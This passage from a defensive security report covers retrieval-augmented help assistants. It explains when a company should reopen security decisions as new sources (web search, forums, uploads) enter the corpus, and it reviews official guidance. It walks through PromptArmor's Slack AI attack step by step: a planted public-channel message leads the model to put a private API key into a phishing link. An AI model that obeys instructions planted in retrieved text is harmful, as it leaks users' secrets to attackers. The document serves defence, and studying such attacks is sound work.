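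Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% (3 divided by 129), even if the scenarios are a fair sample of real attacks. The developer also reported this result for its own software, which may have protections that the help assistant lacks. For example, Anthropic measured a browser attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with its latest safeguards. Still, an operator choosing a model in 2026 can reasonably expect far fewer successful injections than a year earlier, whichever corpus the text comes from.

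### Limiting what the assistant can do

A system can also be designed so that a successful injection does little damage. Anthropic notes that browser agents are attractive targets because they can open URLs, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. An attacker can do much less through an assistant that can only write plain text.

The strictest limit applies to every answer and assumes nothing about the writers. If the assistant never displays images or outside links, it doesn't matter whether the text behind an answer came from an employee or a stranger. But the company would lose the screenshots that make its help answers useful. It could instead make the limit depend on what the model has read. Let A(d) be the set of actions that the company allows after the model reads passage d. For a context C that contains several passages, the assistant may do only what all of them allow:

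A(C) = ⋂ A(d), for every d in C

An answer based only on help pages could then include images and links. If the context also contained a forum post, a web page or a customer's file, the answer would be plain text. This rule relies on correct provenance records, and an attacker who edits a help page still gets the full set of actions. The plain-text restriction has to last for the rest of the conversation, because the earlier text may still be in the model's context when the customer asks the next question.

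Cordon-MAS, which Mohanty and colleagues describe, restricts what the answering model reads. One model turns the retrieved documents into a list of claims, another compares the claims with each other, and a third writes the answer from the claims that pass. The third model never receives the original text, so an instruction in a document can't reach it directly. The documents could still mislead the first model, which reads them in full, but that model doesn't need tools. Each question takes three or four model calls in sequence.

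Permission checks at retrieval also reduce the damage, by limiting which private documents can appear beside a planted one.

### A false statement with no instruction in it

Suppose someone writes on the forum that the refund period is now 60 days. Like the fraudster's telephone number, this claim contains no instruction for a detector to find or for the model to resist. The company can therefore learn almost nothing from Opus 5's results against injection about how the model would handle the claim. Xu and colleagues likewise say that detecting injections doesn't prevent corpus poisoning.

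Limits on actions don't help much either, because the harm is in the answer itself, even if it is plain text. Cordon-MAS would pass on the refund period as a claim and could catch the error only if another document contradicted it. Filters that look for odd wording fail here, as they do on the Reddit snippets, because a false sentence can be well written.

The company needs to compare claims with a more reliable source, so it again matters who wrote what. It could keep a short list of facts, such as prices, refund terms and contact details, that the assistant may take only from the help pages. A forum post about refunds would then have no effect, however many accounts repeated it. For facts the company doesn't publish, such as another firm's calendar settings, it could show the customer where the answer came from and say that staff haven't checked it.

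An insider can put a false figure even in the help pages. Mohanty and colleagues describe RAGShield, a separate system designed for this case. In their example, an employee changes a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The edit barely alters the page's vector, so checks based on similarity miss it. RAGShield extracts the numbers, compares them with several other sources and checks whether the change came when an update was due. This suits tax figures, which appear in several official documents. But a company's refund period may appear on only one page, in which case a second employee's approval is probably the better check.

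The table compares the defences across the four kinds of corpus. Where no experiment has tested a combination, the entry is an inference from how the defence works.

| Defence | First-party corpus | Open-web corpus | User-generated content | Uploaded corpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved sources and review | Strong, except against stolen accounts and mistaken reviewers | Weak, because pages and owners change | Strong only for threads that staff can check | Identifies the uploader, but often not the writer |
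| Separate indexes and source labels | Protects facts reserved for the help pages | Keeps web pages away from those facts only | Keeps posts away from those facts only | Separates customers' files from the help pages, but not a bad file from a good one |
| Voting among passages | Credible limit on planted passages, but often too few genuine ones | Useful when many independent sites cover the question | Fails if one person can open many accounts | Fails when only one file covers the question |
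| Separating instructions from data | Rarely needed, but useful after a break-in | Useful, though the attacker can keep revising the page | Useful, with some risk to the attacker of removal | Useful, especially where private files are nearby |
| Limits on actions | Can be loose if provenance is reliable | Should be strict | Should be strict | Should be strictest, because there are secrets to leak |
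| Protection against a fluent false statement | Editorial checks | Comparison with independent sites | Facts reserved for the help pages | Comparison with the original file or its sender |

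## Why and when must a security decision for a closed corpus be reopened?

When only staff wrote the pages that the help assistant could retrieve, the software company had good reasons to leave out several defences, and it recorded those reasons. Somebody now has to notice when one of them stops being true, which is difficult because the change that makes it untrue may not alter the assistant's code or model.

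### The argument from premises

A decision to accept a risk or leave out a control depends on assumptions about who can write to the corpus, what the documents contain and what the assistant can do. If a new source makes one of these assumptions false, the company's reason for the decision no longer holds. The company may reach the same decision again, but it needs another reason.

Take the decision not to scan retrieved passages for instructions. Suppose a scanner would cost £20,000 a year, mostly in staff time spent on false alarms, and would halve an attacker's chance of success. On cost alone, the company should do without it if

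C > n × h × (P − P′)

Here C is the yearly cost, n is the number of attempted attacks a year, h is the harm from each success, and P and P′ are the chances of success without and with the scanner. In the invented example at the start, an attack on the help pages succeeded once in 8,000 tries, and adding a public forum raised this to about once in eight. With 100 attempts a year and £5,000 of harm from each success, the figures are:

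| Corpus | Expected yearly loss without a scanner | Loss that the scanner would prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help pages only | £62.50 | £31.25 |
| Help pages and forum | £62,500 | £31,250 |

The company was right to do without the scanner at first, but should buy it once it adds the forum, even though the scanner's price, the model and the code haven't changed. The number of attempted attacks would probably rise too, since far more people could make one.

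Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. If the company runs its usual test questions the day after it adds the forum, the answers will probably be as good as before, because nobody has planted anything yet. The test covers only text already in the index, but the security decision depended on who could add text later.

A premise can also be false from the beginning. The owners of the shops whose chatbots repeated customer reviews may have believed that only they could write to the corpus. If so, they were already wrong on the first day, and waiting for something to change wouldn't have helped them. The company therefore has to check each premise when it makes the decision as well as when it adds a source.

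### When a review changes nothing

Some changes don't affect any of the premises behind the security decision. If the same staff write another 4,000 help pages and approve them in the same way, the corpus doubles but nobody new can write to it.

In other cases a premise stops being true but the decision is still right. An assistant that had always answered in plain text would need no new rule about links and images when the company added a forum. The company might also reopen a decision and find that the missing control wouldn't help. For example, a scanner that looks for instructions wouldn't catch a forum post that gives the wrong refund period.

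A short comparison can show whether a full review is worth the time. Let W be the set of parties who can write to the corpus, S the kinds of private data the model can read and A the actions the assistant can take. Let W′, S′ and A′ be the same sets after the change. The company needs a review if

W′ ⊄ W, or S′ ⊄ S, or A′ ⊄ A

The security decision needs a review if the change adds a writer, a kind of private data or an action. Checking for these additions isn't enough, because the decision to treat passages as true also assumes that staff keep the pages up to date, and they can stop doing so without adding any of the three.

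A change can also make a premise true again. If the company closes the forum, removes its posts from the index, and deletes any saved notes and cached answers based on those posts, it could stop scanning.

### Changes that nobody records as security changes

The people who add a source are often trying to solve some other problem, and may not think of the security team.

| Change | Who might make it | What it adds |
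| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search when the help pages have no answer | A product manager who wants fewer unanswered questions | Anyone who can publish a page can write to the corpus |
| A connector to a shared drive or ticket system | An administrator who approves a permission request | Colleagues and correspondents can write to the corpus, and the model can read private files |
| Comments under indexed pages | The website team | Every visitor who comments can write to the corpus |
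| Public editing of a supplier's manuals | The supplier | Anyone with an account on the supplier's site can write to the corpus |
| One index for several customers | An engineer who wants to cut costs | One customer's question can reach another's files |
| A tool that issues refunds | The billing team | A planted document can cost the company money |

Web search is easy to overlook when it runs only as a fallback. The company could test the assistant's 100 most common questions without triggering a search, because the help pages answer all of them. The questions that trigger a search are often unusual enough to fall into a data void.

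Comments on an approved page can enter the index without anyone changing the indexer. The page keeps its address and stays on the approved list, so a crawler that copies whole pages will collect the comments on its next visit.

The supplier's change is even harder to catch. A rule that requires a review after each change the software company makes would miss it, so somebody has to check the supplier's site periodically. If the checks are T months apart and the supplier is equally likely to open its manuals at any time, the company will find out T/2 months later on average, which is six months with annual checks and about six weeks with quarterly ones.

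Adding the refund tool doesn't change the sources or who can write to them. When the company accepted forum posts, the worst result was bad advice. If the assistant can pay refunds, the same post might make it send money to the wrong person. A reviewer who looked only at new sources would miss this risk.

### Slack AI in August 2024

Until 14 August 2024, Slack's workplace assistant, Slack AI, read only messages. That day it also began to use files from channels and direct messages, including uploaded documents and Google Drive files, although administrators could restrict this.

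The security company PromptArmor reported a flaw to Slack the same day. It had finished testing before the change, so its tests involved only messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes the attack as follows:

1. A developer keeps an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel.
2. An attacker with an account in the same workspace creates a public channel, which nobody else joins, and posts an instruction there.
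3. The developer asks Slack AI for the key. The system retrieves both messages, because it searches public channels even if the user hasn't joined them.
4. The model follows the instruction. It replies with what looks like an error message and a link for logging in again, and the link's address contains the key.
5. The developer clicks the link, which sends the key to the attacker's server.

The attacker couldn't open the private channel and didn't need to know what it contained. The answer cited only the developer's own message, and the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, the planted message put a phishing link into a summary of one person's messages, and this time Slack AI cited the attacker's channel. Checking the cited sources therefore might or might not have led a victim to the cause.

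Slack asked PromptArmor for more information on 15 August and asked another question the next day. On 19 August, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in PromptArmor's first video was in a public channel, and that letting every member search public channels was "intended behavior". PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch that day. On 21 August, Slack (2024) said the flaw could have let someone with an account in the same workspace phish users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances".

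Slack's first reply was correct about who could read public channels, but the attack depended on who could write in them. Letting all employees search every public channel does little harm when a person reads the results, since most people would ignore a strange message addressed to a language model. It is riskier when a model reads those messages together with private ones. Slack therefore needed to reconsider a rule that suited ordinary search once a model was writing answers from the results.

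Adding files also weakened the premise that an attacker needs an account. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* treats the attacker as an insider, which fits the attack PromptArmor tested through messages. After 14 August, an outsider might have needed only to get an employee to download a PDF containing hidden instructions and upload it to Slack. This route is plausible but untested. PromptArmor considered it highly likely to work, but it sells monitoring of AI products and so has an interest in such warnings. Slack's statement doesn't mention files.

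### The help assistant after three additions

Suppose the software company adds web search in January, its customer forum in April and customer uploads in July. Each addition brings in different writers and risks:

| | Help pages only | Web search | Forum | Customer uploads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New writers | None | Anyone who can publish a page | Anyone who can open an account | Customers, and whoever sends them files |
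| Cost of writing | Stealing an account or recruiting an insider | A few dollars a year for a domain, plus the work of ranking | Usually nothing | An email to a customer, or a subscription |
| Exposure | High for questions that few pages cover | Depends on search ranking, and highest in data voids | High in a thread that matches a common question | High, because few of the customer's files compete |
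| Worst effect | A false support number or a link that leaks the chat | The same, from a stranger's page | The same, for everyone whose question retrieves the post | An outsider obtains a customer's contract |
| Data at risk | What customers type | What customers type | What customers type | Private files as well |

The company then goes back to its four original decisions. "Withdrawn" means that the decision no longer applies to the new source:

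| Original decision | After web search | After the forum | After uploads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't scan passages for instructions | Withdrawn for web pages | Withdrawn for posts | Withdrawn for files |
| Show links and images as they appear | Changed: only if the model has read nothing but help pages | Kept as changed in January | Kept as changed in January |
| Treat passages as true | Changed: only help pages may supply prices, refund terms and contact details | Changed: answers also say that staff haven't checked the post | Changed: answers name the file and present its contents as the file's claims |
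| Keep everything in one index without permissions | Kept, because live results are public and stay out of the index | Changed: posts get their own index | Withdrawn: each search covers only files the customer may read |

All four decisions still hold for help pages. A customer who asks only how to reset a password still gets the screenshot.

The tables treat each addition separately, so they don't show the risk of combining them. In January, the company concluded that web search put only the chat at risk. From July, the assistant can read a contract and then search the web, so a hidden instruction in an uploaded file could make it put the contract's terms into a search query or a web address it visits. ShadowLeak extracted data from ChatGPT's research agent in a similar way. Removing links from answers wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant itself sends the request.

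The company therefore has to reopen its January decision in July, even though web search works as it did before. It could turn off web search for the rest of any conversation in which the model has read a private file. The number of pairs to consider also grows quickly, because k sources and tools make k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The four sources make six pairs, and adding a refund tool would make ten.

### What official guidance requires

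The European Telecommunications Standards Institute, or ETSI, has the most directly relevant standard. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) developed from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), and the wording of the two is nearly identical on this subject. The UK code is voluntary as a whole, but it separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). Four of the provisions they share bear on a changed corpus:

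- Developers and operators should review and update their threat models regularly.
- They shall do threat modelling when somebody adds or updates a setting or configuration option.
- If the system interacts with other systems or data sources, they shall give it only the permissions it needs and assess the risks.
- Developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again.

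Turning on web search changes the assistant's settings, and adding a connector gives it permissions on another data source, so both fall under a requirement. Comments under a help page and edits to a supplier's manuals don't change the assistant's settings or permissions, so only the recommendation to review regularly clearly applies to them. Neither text lists a new retrieval source as a reason for a review, although an operator could reasonably count one as a configuration change.

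Sotiropoulos explains in the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, that "regularly" can mean anything from continuous checks for high-risk systems to annual ones for lower-risk systems. An assistant with a closed corpus would probably get annual checks. If the supplier then let the public edit its manuals, the risk rating that sets this schedule would be out of date, but the checks would stay annual until somebody noticed.

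Sotiropoulos also recommends that retrieval systems log the identifiers of the documents they retrieve and keep dated copies of smaller reference collections. The company could use these logs to find out when an unfamiliar source first reached the model.

Another gap is that ETSI and the UK government both define data poisoning as an attack on training data, which doesn't cover a false forum post that the assistant retrieves. Their introductions mention indirect prompt injection, but a team that worked only through the attacks listed in the threat-modelling provision (data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference) could overlook both indirect prompt injection and planted documents that contain false information.

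In May 2025, ETSI published its own guide, which gives examples of changes that call for new threat modelling. One example, allowing community contributions or plugins, is similar to adding a forum, but the risks listed for it are malicious code and unintended functions. For chatbots, the guide recommends listing each proposed integration with its permissions and asking a security specialist what harm it could do. It also refers operators to "excessive agency", a risk in the top ten for language-model applications published by the software-security organisation OWASP, in which a system can act beyond its intended scope. This review should identify the refund tool as a risk. The guide also advises examining what would happen if the chatbot used its integrations in the wrong order, which might reveal the danger of reading a contract and then searching the web.

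US guidance focuses more on the data itself. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced a joint information sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and international partners. The sheet covers data that organisations use to train and operate AI systems, which appears to include a retrieval corpus. The agencies recommend digital signatures and provenance tracking, and discuss risks from data suppliers, maliciously modified data and data that drifts over time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that external datasets may be crowdsourced or carefully curated. Provenance records would help the company see that a source had moved from one group to the other, but someone would still have to check them.

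The US standards agency NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025 and asked readers in it whether its choice of topics was sufficient. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), the draft received more than 1,400 comments, and the agency was still discussing changes in spring 2026. An operator therefore shouldn't treat the draft as a settled requirement.

### Distrust every source or review each new one

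The company can avoid all these reviews by treating every retrieved passage as untrusted from the first day, even if staff wrote it. It then doesn't depend on the website team to report new comments or on the supplier to announce a change. It also gets some protection against insiders and stolen accounts. This approach fits David C's advice to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model has. Some measures are also hard to add later. For example, if the company never recorded where its passages came from, it may have to rebuild the index to find out.

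The alternative is to fit the controls to the sources and review them at each change. ETSI's guide does this by rating indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a recruitment chatbot and a low risk for one that summarises internal documentation. The difference makes sense because strangers write CVs. But the low rating is safe only if insiders wrote the internal documents, and Schneider found that teams often don't check this.

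Distrusting everything also has drawbacks. If a scanner wrongly flagged 5% of the 4,000 help pages, staff would have to check 200 harmless pages. Customers would lose their screenshots. And the assistant can't distrust every fact, because it couldn't answer a question about refunds without trusting the company's own refund page.

The choice depends partly on how often companies notice that a source has changed. Imagine four companies that start the year with closed corpora and the invented costs used above. Two stay closed. The other two add a forum on the first day; one notices the risk and adds a control, and the other doesn't. Suppose the control costs C a year and would prevent £31,250 of losses on an open corpus. If all four run it from the start, they pay 4C. If they wait, one pays C and another loses £31,250. Ignoring the tiny savings on closed corpora, running the control everywhere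 is cheaper if

4C < C + 31,250

That means any control costing less than about £10,400 a year. If both companies had noticed, waiting would have cost less, whatever the price of the control.

The £20,000 scanner fails this test, so the company should wait until it has a source that needs scanning. It should pass retrieved text to the model as tool output from the start, instead of adding it to the operator's instructions, because doing so costs very little and reduced successful attacks in Kaya and colleagues' simulated shop. It should also record provenance while that is still easy.

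The company can also make a missed change less likely. Its indexer could reject any source that nobody has registered, much as GOV.UK Chat's indexer rejects unregistered types of content. To register a source, an employee would fill in a form stating who can write to it, what private data it contains and what the assistant may do after reading it. The same form could cover new tools. The indexer would still accept the supplier's manuals after the supplier opened them to the public, because their address was already registered. Somebody would therefore have to keep checking the outside sites by hand.
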